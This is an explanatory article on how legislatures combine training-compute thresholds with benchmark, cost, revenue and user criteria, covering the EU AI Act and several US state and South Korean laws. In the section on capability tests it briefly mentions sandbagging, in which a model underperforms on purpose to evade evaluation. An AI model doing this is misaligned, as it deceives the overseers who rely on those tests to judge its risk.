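# Adding benchmark, cost, energy and societal-use criteria to compute thresholds in AI regulation

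## What a compute threshold is and how other criteria can be joined to it

A compute threshold is a fixed amount of computation above which a legal duty or presumption applies to an AI model. The computation is the arithmetic that the developer's computers perform during training, when they adjust the model's internal numbers to fit large quantities of data. In the best-known example, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model, one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, carries "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. A 2023 American executive order set a reporting duty for models above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it.

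Compute appeals to legislators because developers can measure it and because it roughly tracks a model's capability. Since the match is only rough, several writers want the law to consider other criteria as well. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, mentions proposals to add criteria based on performance on benchmarks (standardised tests for AI models), financial cost, energy use, and integration into society. The article presents these partly as a safeguard against developers who count compute creatively to stay under the threshold.

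### Triggers and duties

A trigger is any condition that brings a model or its developer within a rule's scope, and the duties are what the developer must then do. Under the AI Act, a provider whose model passes the training-compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. A legislature could change the trigger and keep these duties, or keep the threshold and require only registration.

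In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) divide the design of a compute threshold rule into five questions: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which metric to identify those models by, what value of the metric to use, and what to require of developers whose models exceed it. Proposals to add criteria concern the metric and its value, not the requirements.

A trigger can be over-inclusive, catching models that do not warrant the duties, or under-inclusive, missing models that do. How much either error matters depends on the duties. An unnecessary notification takes a developer an afternoon, but waiting months for an unnecessary licence may shut the developer out of a market. Heim and Koessler conclude that a crude metric should trigger only light, reversible duties, and that heavier ones should wait for a better measure of risk. They add that most AI law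 should not depend on compute at all. Copyright duties in the AI Act, for instance, bind the providers of all general-purpose models, and discrimination in hiring comes largely from how an employer uses a system.

### Counting training compute

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. It is easy to confuse with the speed of a chip, which is measured in operations per second. The two differ in the same way as the distance a car has covered and its speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of the Nvidia A100, a processor that can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, 10^25 operations would take one A100 about 53,000 weeks.

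Developers can reckon the total from their hardware in this way, using the number of chips, the hours they ran and the speed they really achieved. They can also reckon it from the design of the model, with a formula that researchers use throughout the field:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments into which the developer splits the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the model processes a token and predicts the next one, and each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. The training program then compares the prediction with the actual next token, and a backward pass calculates how each parameter should change. This takes about twice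 as many operations as the forward pass, which adds another 4. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) presents this calculation and omits a further term, for the length of text the model handles at once, because it is small in most large models. That study also leaves out the parameters that convert tokens into numbers, while the later "Chinchilla" study counts every parameter. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines this difference.

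Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is a simple case. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta gives the same total in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, needs more care because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Its network contains many sub-networks, the "experts", and sends each token to only a few of them. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and its pre-training used 14.8 trillion tokens. Idle parameters do no arithmetic, so the formula takes the active ones. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, follows this convention in its own table of compute estimates. The result is:

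6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

An official who mistakenly entered 671 billion would get about 6 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the European threshold.

Both sums cover pre-training, the long first stage on general text. A legal rule must also specify what else counts towards the total. For the AI Act, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) do this in an annex. Providers should count, as a general rule, all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and the generation of any synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible. A developer who generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the computation for all 100. The total excludes evaluation runs and discarded experiments. Providers may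 choose their own method if they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%, so a reported 9 × 10^24 could mean a true figure of nearly 1.2 × 10^25.

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They report that fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the total, and that the largest addition they know of is about 14%, excluding one small robotics model. Many downstream companies also fine-tune the same base model repeatedly, and recounting compute each time would burden them for little gain in accuracy.

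### Why compute is only a proxy for danger

Legislators want to find dangerous models, but compute is only indirectly related to danger. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which more compute lowers a model's loss (a measure of its prediction errors), lower loss tends to bring greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring greater risk. Researchers have measured the first link many times and call the regularities they found scaling laws. The later links are less predictable. Capability sometimes increases in jumps. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts that during the development of GPT-3, early models scored close to zero on arithmetic, and performance then rose well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Risk also depends on many factors outside the model, including how many people want to misuse it, whether AI helps defenders as much as attackers, and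 how well institutions cope with failures.

The correlation between compute and risk weakens with each link in this chain. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three links had a correlation of 0.8, that the relations were linear, and that nothing else connected compute with risk. The correlation between compute and risk would then be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51.

The chain also shifts over time, because training methods improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a common estimate, for both image classifiers and language models, that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. On that estimate, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP at the start would take about 4 × 10^24 a year later and about 6 × 10^23 after three years, while the statutory threshold stayed the same. The evidence for such estimates is thin. Heim and Koessler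 found only a few papers on the subject, and no agreement on which measure of performance to use or at what stage of a model's life to take it. This uncertainty matters for drafting a threshold, because the compute needed for a given capability would fall sixteenfold in two years if the true doubling time were six months, but only fourfold if it were twelve.

Individual models vary widely around any average. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took more than eleven times as much training compute as DeepSeek's V3, which was released five months later. On MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge and reasoning, DeepSeek reports 75.9 for V3 and Meta reports 73.3 for Llama. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they report 59.1 and 51.1. Each company ran its own tests, possibly under different conditions, so the small gaps mean little. Still, nobody could guess the difference in compute from these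 scores. Efficiency that doubles every nine months would explain a factor of about 1.5 over five months. Much of the remainder probably reflects decisions by the two teams. Meta, for example, chose a conventional design, which uses every parameter for every token, because it wanted stable training.

Small models can also learn from large ones, which is called distillation. DeepSeek transferred reasoning ability into V3 from its R1 series, and Meta used its 405-billion-parameter model to improve the smaller Llama 3 models. *UberWeb* puts the training compute of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model at 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a fiftieth of the 405-billion-parameter model's total. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the provider of a smaller model trained this way need not count the compute used to train the larger model, but it must count the compute used to generate private training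 data with it.

Developers improve models after pre-training by fine-tuning them, connecting them to tools or finding better ways to prompt them. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these enhancements can match a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* quotes a range that reaches 30-fold. With a 20-fold gain, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would perform like one trained with 2 × 10^25, but its official compute count would barely change. Regulators can add a safety buffer by setting the threshold perhaps ten times lower than the level that causes concern. In 2024, Heim and Koessler doubted that post-training work would let a model skip several generations of scaling, partly because some techniques work better on larger models. They allow that pre-training might come to matter less for a model's final abilities, which would weaken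 this forecast.

Some of a model's ability comes from computation at the time of use. A user can ask for step-by-step reasoning, or ask the same question many times and keep the best answer. Training compute doesn't include this extra computation. A developer can therefore stay below the threshold by training a model with less compute, and reach the same performance by using more compute on each answer.

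A few hazards do not depend on general capability. MegaSyn, a tool for designing drug molecules, produced tens of thousands of toxic candidates in under six hours after its users set it to favour toxicity instead of avoiding it. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, used very little compute compared with a leading language model. A compute threshold low enough to cover such specialised tools would also cover many harmless general models.

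### Four ways to join criteria

A second criterion can narrow the reach of a compute threshold or widen it, depending on how the rule connects the two.

A rule may require a model to meet both a compute threshold and a second criterion. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations only if that computation had also cost more than $100 million. Adding a required condition can remove models from coverage but cannot add any. This reduces over-inclusion, but it also exempts any dangerous model that fails either condition. The price of computation determines which condition is harder to meet. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, assuming cheaply rented chips. At that price, a developer could have used roughly 1.4 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied.

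If the criteria are joined by "or" instead of "and", meeting either one is enough, so a new criterion can add models to the list but not remove any. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability evaluations in this way to make sure the most capable models are covered, and combining compute with the number of users to make sure the most widely used ones are. A modest model with a very large number of users would then be covered. However, each added criterion produces its own false positives, and developers have to monitor every measure that could bring them into scope.

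The criteria can be applied in sequence, with compute as an inexpensive first filter and a closer test after it. The regulator applies the compute threshold to everyone, since developers know the figure before training begins, and requires expensive evaluations only for models above it. Heim and Koessler recommend this arrangement, citing the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose ecological assessments first check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and go further only if it does. Similarly, the AI Act allows a provider above 10^25 FLOP to argue that its model poses no systemic risk. If the closer test decides which duties remain, the final list of models is the same as under an "and" rule with the same two cut-offs. The sequence requires fewer evaluations, so the regulator can set the compute threshold low, but models below it are still not evaluated.

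Designation lets an authority decide, model by model, whether the rules apply. The AI Act allows the Commission to designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, whatever its compute. The Commission must consider a list of factors, including the number of parameters, the training data and the number of users, but applies no formula to them. Designation can cover a model that falls below every fixed threshold. However, developers cannot work out in advance whether a model will be designated, and the authority must learn of the model and gather evidence about it before it can act.

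### The effect on errors, with invented numbers

Suppose a regulator has two tests for finding dangerous models in a group of 100, of which 10 are dangerous and 90 are harmless. Each test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. The tests' errors are independent, so a dangerous model missed by one test is no more likely to be missed by the other.

An "or" rule misses a dangerous model only if both tests miss it, which happens with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the rule catches 96% of dangerous models. It clears a harmless model only if both tests clear it, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so it flags 19% of harmless models. An "and" rule catches 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of dangerous models and flags 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of harmless ones.

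| Rule | Dangerous models caught, of 10 | Harmless models flagged, of 90 | Dangerous share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 8.0 (80%) | 9.0 (10%) | 47% |
| Either test, independent errors | 9.6 (96%) | 17.1 (19%) | 36% |
| Both tests, independent errors | 6.4 (64%) | 0.9 (1%) | 88% |
| Either test, errors correlated at 0.5 | 8.8 (88%) | 13.1 (14.5%) | 40% |
| Both tests, errors correlated at 0.5 | 7.2 (72%) | 5.0 (5.5%) | 59% |

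Running the tests in sequence gives the same result as the "and" rule with less work, because only the 17 models that the filter flags need the closer test. The regulator can use some of the saved effort to test more models under a looser filter. If the filter caught 95% of the dangerous models and flagged 40% of the harmless ones, about 46 models would go on to the closer test. The full duties would then apply to 7.6 dangerous models instead of 6.4, along with 3.6 harmless ones, but this would take nearly three times as many evaluations.

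Assuming that the two tests err independently overstates the benefit of adding the second. Real criteria tend to rise and fall together, because a model that uses more compute generally costs more, scores higher and attracts more users. The last two rows of the table therefore assume a correlation of 0.5 between the two tests' errors, within the dangerous group and within the harmless group. The chance that both tests miss a dangerous model then rises from 4% to 12%, which halves the "or" rule's gain over a single test. The "and" rule flags five harmless models instead of about one, though it also misses fewer dangerous ones. At a correlation of 1, the second test would always give the same result as the first, so adding it would change nothing. All these rates are invented, and regulators cannot simply replace them with measured ones, because measuring them would require an agreed list of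 dangerous models to check a trigger against.

Some candidate criteria overlap with compute more than others. At any given date, training cost measures nearly the same thing as compute, since ten times the operations cost about ten times as much money. But Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years, so a cost threshold and a compute threshold that cover the same models when a law passes will soon cover different ones.

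## Criteria already written into law

Lawmakers in the European Union, three American states and South Korea combine training compute with other criteria. In the EU, compute creates a presumption about a model's capabilities, and the European Commission can add models by individual decision. California, New York and Illinois impose light duties above a compute threshold and heavier ones only on developers with large revenues. South Korea's rule covers a model only if it meets two conditions besides compute. California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act also required the compute to cost more than $100 million.

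| Law | Compute line (operations) | Added criterion | Way of combining | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 51 and 52 | More than 10^25 | Capabilities; for designation, the Annex XIII list, which includes benchmarks and user numbers | Compute raises a presumption that the provider can rebut; the Commission can designate other models | In force; line unchanged in the text of 27 July 2026 |
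| California SB 1047 | More than 10^26 | Computation worth over $100 million | Both required | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Developer's yearly revenue above $500 million | Compute alone brings light duties; compute and revenue together bring heavier ones | Enacted September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act, first version | More than 10^26 | Compute cost above $100 million; distillation from a covered model | Compute and cost both required, or distillation | Became law in 2025; replaced in 2026 |
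| New York RAISE Act, amended | More than 10^26 | Developer's yearly revenue above $500 million | As in SB 53 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Developer's yearly revenue above $500 million | As in SB 53, with a yearly audit among the heavier duties | Signed July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027, some duties in 2028 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act, Article 32 | 10^26 | State-of-the-art technology; risk of broad and serious impact | All three required | In force since 22 January 2026; fines generally deferred for at least a year |

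### Capability and compute in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 51* page reproduces the Act's rule for classifying models as it stood on 27 July 2026. A general-purpose AI model falls into the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. Providers and officials are to judge those capabilities with suitable technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks. The 10^25-operation figure appears only in the article's second paragraph, as a ground for presuming that a model has these capabilities. In legal form, the EU already has a capability test, and compute is evidence of the likely result.

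The preamble to the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models (European Commission, *Recital 111*). This standard rises whenever a better model appears, while the compute threshold stays fixed. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations may therefore fall far behind the leading models within two years and still be presumed to have high-impact capabilities. An efficient model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations may match the leading models, and so meet the legal definition, without triggering the presumption.

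The provider of that efficient model would still have to notify the Commission. The European Commission's *Article 52* page shows that the duty to notify applies to any model that meets the capability condition, whatever its compute. But neither article names a benchmark, a passing score or a reference model. The provider would have to decide for itself whether its model had matched the frontier, and an official who disagreed would have no fixed score to cite, whereas the compute presumption gives both a figure they can check.

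Recital 111 calls compute "one of the relevant approximations" for capability and asks for benchmarks and indicators to supplement it. The recital also allows future thresholds to take account of how a provider will market a model and how many users it may affect. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers on the law, says the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models. It adds that only a handful of companies were then developing models with systemic risk, and that training at 10^25 operations cost tens of millions of euros.

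Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds, and to supplement the benchmarks and indicators, as needed to keep up with the state of the art. It would do so by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, in response to developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. These could justify a lower threshold, because each operation now yields more capability, or a higher one, because more companies can afford 10^25 operations and fewer of their models are at the frontier. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, amended other parts of the Act, but the consolidated text of 27 July shows no change to Article 51.

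### Rebuttal and designation

The two-week notification period starts when a model meets the capability condition, or when the provider learns that it will. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the Commission must reject arguments it finds insufficiently substantiated.

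*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a legal commentary, reports that a provider contesting its model's systemic-risk classification must base its case on the model's capabilities. On that reading, a company with a large model could not escape the duties by showing that few people or businesses use it directly. Evidence about such use can only bring a model into the class, through designation, whereas evidence about capability can also take one out.

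The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel. It can also designate a model that presents systemic risks if the provider failed to notify the Commission about it. A provider that disagrees with a designation can request a reassessment six months after the decision, and must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since then. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The Commission must also publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. It is unclear whether the Commission has designated any model under this power.

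### The criteria in Annex XIII

When it considers a designation, the Commission must make an overall assessment using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. As the legislators adopted it in 2024, the annex lists seven:

- (a) the number of parameters in the model;
- (b) the quality or size of the data set, for example in tokens;
- (c) the amount of training compute, either in floating-point operations or as indicated by a combination of other variables, such as the estimated cost, duration and energy consumption of training;
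- (d) the model's types of input and output, such as text or images, the state of the art for each type, and special kinds of data such as biological sequences;
- (e) benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, including the number of tasks it can do without further training, its ability to learn new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use;
- (f) whether the model has a high impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach, which the Commission must presume once the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union;
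- (g) the number of registered end-users.

Cost, training time and energy use appear only in criterion (c), as ways of indicating compute. They could help an official who has no access to a developer's training records but can estimate its electricity use or its spending on chips. A large total budget would not count in itself, because spending on salaries or data licences is a poor indicator of compute. Benchmarks and user numbers are separate criteria. EU law therefore gives independent standing to two of the four additions that *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* mentions, benchmarks and integration into society, the latter at least as far as user numbers measure it. It treats the other two, financial cost and energy, as substitutes for a compute figure.

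The criteria on size overlap heavily, since anyone can work out a conventional language model's compute from its parameters and training tokens. An official who counted each as a separate reason for designation would count much the same fact more than once. The annex also does not specify whether "parameters" means all of a model's parameters or only the active ones, which are far fewer in a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3.

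Criterion (d) lets the Commission consider hazards that general scores could miss, such as an unusual ability to work with biological sequences. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose AI models, so a program that only predicts protein structures would probably not qualify, however dangerous it was. Criterion (e) covers benchmarks in broad terms but, like Article 51, sets no test or score.

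The only number in the annex is 10,000 business users, and it has less legal force than the 10^25 compute threshold. A model that crosses the compute threshold enters the systemic-risk class unless its provider rebuts the presumption. When a model reaches 10,000 business users, the Commission must presume that it has a high impact on the market, but it still has to weigh the other criteria before deciding whether to classify the model. The provider has no duty to notify anyone on reaching that number. Criterion (g) has no figure, so a consumer service with hundreds of millions of registered users raises no presumption under the annex unless it also has enough business users. Deciding how to count either group is also difficult.

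### From the cost of a model to the revenue of its developer

California's SB 1047 used both compute and money to define a covered model. Under the text in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), held by AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, the developer reasonably assesses the cost of the training computation using the average market price of cloud computing when training starts, not what it actually paid. A company that owned its chips would therefore have used the same price as one that rented them, and staff costs and failed experiments would not have counted.

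The bill had a second pair of thresholds for models that a developer makes by fine-tuning a covered model: at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, which puts 3 × 10^25 operations at about $21 million. At that rate, any fine-tuned model that met the compute condition would also have met the dollar condition, whereas for newly trained models the dollar condition would have been the stricter of the two. The dollar figure for fine-tuning may have been a late addition, since an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee gives only the compute figure.

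Joining the conditions also seems to have created a gap in the bill. Developers had some duties for "derivatives" of their covered models, including fine-tuned copies below 3 × 10^25 operations. Read literally, the definition includes such a copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 would be neither a covered model nor a derivative. The drafters are unlikely to have wanted this, because cheap fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, a danger the bill addresses elsewhere.

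SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, classifies developers by training compute and revenue and has no cost condition for models. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or started to train, a general model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" also had, together with its affiliates, gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. All frontier developers must publish a basic report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Large ones must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must publish summaries of their risk assessments and send summaries to the state about models they use internally.

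The heavier duties apply only to developers that exceed both the compute and revenue thresholds. A company with $50 billion in revenue and a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations has no duties as a frontier developer, because it is below the compute threshold of 10^26. A start-up that uses investors' money to cross that threshold has only the lighter duties until its revenue grows. It can then become a large developer on 1 January without changing its model, because the test uses the previous year's revenue. The statute does not settle the empirical question of whether revenue is a sensible guide to the risks a company creates or to the burden it can bear.

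SB 53 also counts compute used after the original training run, including for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material changes that the developer makes. But its definition of a frontier developer refers to compute that the developer itself has used or intends to use, so a company that downloads a very large model and adds a little fine-tuning appears to stay outside the law.

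New York's RAISE Act began closer to SB 1047. According to *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*, a summary by the law firm Falcon Rappaport & Berkman, the first version covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, as well as models that a developer had distilled from such a model. The cost condition narrowed the law, while the distillation clause extended it to small models that had acquired abilities from large ones. Few other legal criteria directly address distillation.

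The amended version has no cost threshold and no separate rule for distilled models. The bill that the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January repeals the original article and substitutes definitions nearly identical to California's, with thresholds of 10^26 operations for a frontier model and $500 million in revenue for a large developer. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes the change as aligning New York with California on which models the law covers. The law can now cover models that cost less than $100 million, but a distilled model must itself pass 10^26 operations. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027,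 according to the statute listing, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

New York kept some features of its own. Large developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, renew it every two years, and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. The Act exempts accredited New York colleges and universities doing academic research on AI, however much compute they use. It therefore uses institution type as a criterion alongside compute, but only to grant an exemption.

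Illinois adopted the same two figures in SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Passing the revenue threshold has heavier consequences in Illinois because, from 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* contrasts this requirement with the laws of California and New York. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a redacted report. A developer whose revenue first passes $500 million after the audit requirement begins has 90 days before the requirement applies to it. The state's disclosure and whistleblower rules start a year before the audit requirement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

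Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three state laws as "substantially harmonized" and as a de facto national standard. New York rewrote its definitions to match California's, and Illinois modelled its law largely on both, so the repeated figures are not three independent findings that 10^26 operations and $500 million are the right thresholds. Shared definitions reduce work for companies that operate in several states, which is a good reason to copy them, but copying doesn't test whether they are right. A federal draft bill sets a lower threshold of 10^25 operations.

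### South Korea's three conditions

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 of the Act requires developers of the most advanced AI to manage risks throughout a system's life and to respond to safety incidents. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* lists three conditions that must all hold: the system was trained with at least 10^26 operations, it represents state-of-the-art technology, and it has the potential for widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights. (Eichen gives the compute figure "per second", but the rule concerns the cumulative total.) The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, gives similar criteria.

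As in SB 1047, the added conditions can only remove models from the rule's scope. But SB 1047 used a dollar amount that a developer could calculate, while the Korean conditions require judgement about what counts as state of the art and how serious an effect might be. In practice, people may apply only the compute threshold. BSA's *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026), a software industry association's submission to the Korean government, lists all three conditions as necessary, but a page later describes AI above 10^26 operations as covered without mentioning the other two.

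The submission concerns a draft government notice on how to carry out the Article 32 duties, and it describes a problem that occurs wherever compute accumulates across companies. Under the draft, a company takes on all the duties if its substantial changes bring a model within the rule. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, and another adds 2 × 10^25 in further training. If the model also meets the other two conditions, the second company must assess risks across the whole life of the system, although it may know little about the original data or design. The first company did most of the training but has no duties under Article 32, because its own model stayed below the threshold. BSA asks the government to limit the second company's duties to risks from its own changes. The problem is real, though BSA has an interest in narrow duties because its members include OpenAI,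 Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.

Korean law does set thresholds for reach and revenue, though for a much lighter duty. A foreign AI company without an office in Korea must appoint a local representative if it meets any one of three thresholds: total revenue of about $662 million, AI-service revenue of about $6.6 million, or an average of at least one million daily users in Korea over three months. None of these depends on training compute. The Act also has a category of "high-impact" AI for uses such as energy supply, health care, transport and lending. Systems in this category can be subject to duties because of how they are used, regardless of how much compute was used to train them.

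### Who can change the criteria

Because compute becomes a poorer guide to capability as methods improve, the power to revise a rule matters almost as much as its initial numbers. Among these laws, the EU's AI Act grants the widest power of revision, which it gives to the European Commission. The Commission can change the compute threshold, supplement the benchmarks, and specify and update the criteria in Annex XIII. It could, for example, set a threshold for the number of registered end-users without asking legislators to rewrite the Act.

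SB 1047 would have given California's Government Operations Agency a narrower power. From 2027 the agency could have replaced the compute figures by regulation, but the dollar figures would have changed only with consumer prices. This would have limited the agency's ability to cover smaller models. If it had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, a model just above that threshold would have cost about $7 million by Heim and Koessler's estimate, so the $100 million condition would still have exempted it.

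California's legislators kept the power to change SB 53's definition of a covered developer. An earlier draft let the Attorney General adjust the definition by regulation. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators replaced that power with a yearly report from the Department of Technology, which can only make recommendations. New York and Illinois also provide for official reports that recommend updates, starting in 2028 and 2029 respectively. South Korea sets its compute threshold in the enforcement decree rather than in the Act. A study group that the government launched in March 2026 is reviewing the law, and BSA expects it to examine whether cumulative compute is still a suitable criterion.

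SB 53 lists what the Department of Technology must consider when it recommends new definitions, and the list would apply to any added criterion. The department must consult interested groups and look at national and international standards. It must also consider whether developers can determine before training or deployment that the law will cover them, how complicated that is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute is well suited to early determination, but outsiders often have to estimate it. Benchmark results are poorly suited to it because nobody can test a model before training it, though outsiders with access can repeat the test. The first report is due by 1 January 2027.

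### The political choices behind the numbers

SB 53 shows how bargaining can produce a threshold. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, its drafters responded to opponents by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, exempting models below the compute threshold and dropping a plan for independent audits starting in 2030. The higher revenue threshold spared more companies the heavier duties, but it is not evidence that a developer with $400 million in revenue creates smaller risks than one with $600 million.

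In the findings at the start of SB 53, the legislators also acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. The wording of the statute makes it fairly plain that they accepted the possibility of missing some dangerous models to avoid burdening smaller companies.

Whether such a choice works depends on the models developers build, which are hard to infer from legal wording. When the Korean law took effect, Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*, a news digest and so a weak source, reported that the government believed no existing model met the law's conditions for high-performance AI. If so, the most elaborate "and" rule in the table initially applied to no models.

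## Arguments comparing the candidate criteria

Most published comparisons of these criteria judge each candidate by reasoning about what a good trigger would have to do, rather than by measurement. Nearly all the writers accept that compute is a crude measure of danger. They disagree about whether a crude measure available to officials before training is more useful than a more accurate one available only later.

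### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler judge a trigger by six properties. It should track risk, be cheap to measure, be hard to evade, be available before training and release, be verifiable by outsiders, and rise with a model's cost so that small developers stay below the threshold. They find compute strong on all but tracking risk, which they call compute's most important and perhaps most controversial feature.

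Much of the case for compute thresholds depends on timing. A leading training run can use tens of thousands of chips, so the developer estimates the compute in advance to plan its budget. A rule based on compute can therefore require precautions during training, such as protection against theft of the model, while test results come too late to trigger them.

Compute is also easier for outsiders to check than capability. A cloud company that rents chips to a developer has its own records of their use, so it can confirm the developer's compute figure without seeing the training data or the model's design. Checking a capability claim requires access to the model, and regulators may lack the staff to run the tests. Compute's advantage shrinks when a developer owns its data centres, because no outside company then has the records.

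Heim and Koessler argue that a developer who evades a compute threshold by using less compute, with the same design and training method, gets a weaker and so less risky model. A developer can lower a benchmark score without weakening the model much. Heim and Koessler treat better algorithms, which also reduce the compute a model needs, as natural progress rather than evasion, but the difference matters little to a regulator because the model escapes scrutiny either way. Developers can also stay under a compute threshold through distillation or extra computation on each answer, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds the reuse of existing models. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls compute thresholds "simple and clean, albeit imprecise", and gives them the limited role of selecting models for closer attention.

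### How the alternatives compare

Heim and Koessler rate eleven metrics from low to high on the same properties. They describe the ratings as a first pass, and most are judgements rather than measurements. Training compute gets "medium" for correlation with risk and "high" for ease of measurement, resistance to evasion and outside checking. Capability evaluations get "medium to high" for correlation with risk, "medium" for ease of measurement and outside checking, and "low to medium" for resistance to evasion. On this scale, a regulator who switched from compute to capability evaluations would gain half a step in correlation with risk and lose a step and a half in resistance to evasion. The ratings do not show how much each property should count, so a legislature that cared mainly about correlation with risk could use them to defend the switch.

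Capability tests get low marks for several reasons. Proving that a model lacks an ability is hard, because slightly rewording a question can change the result. Researchers use competing tests for the same skill, so a developer can choose a convenient one. Developers might also make a model underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

The number of users is rated "high for some risks; low for other risks". With more users, a faulty model can affect more people, and more people might misuse it. But the count doesn't measure the risk from a model that is stolen before release or one that pursues goals its developer did not intend. Heim and Koessler consider user numbers easy to measure and hard to evade, but the numbers are unavailable before development, and good estimates are only sometimes available before release.

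A parameter count adds little to a compute figure and is easier to evade, because developers can remove parameters from a model (pruning) without necessarily reducing its abilities.

Effective compute is a more serious rival. It adjusts the raw total for better algorithms:

effective compute = actual training compute × efficiency gain over a reference method

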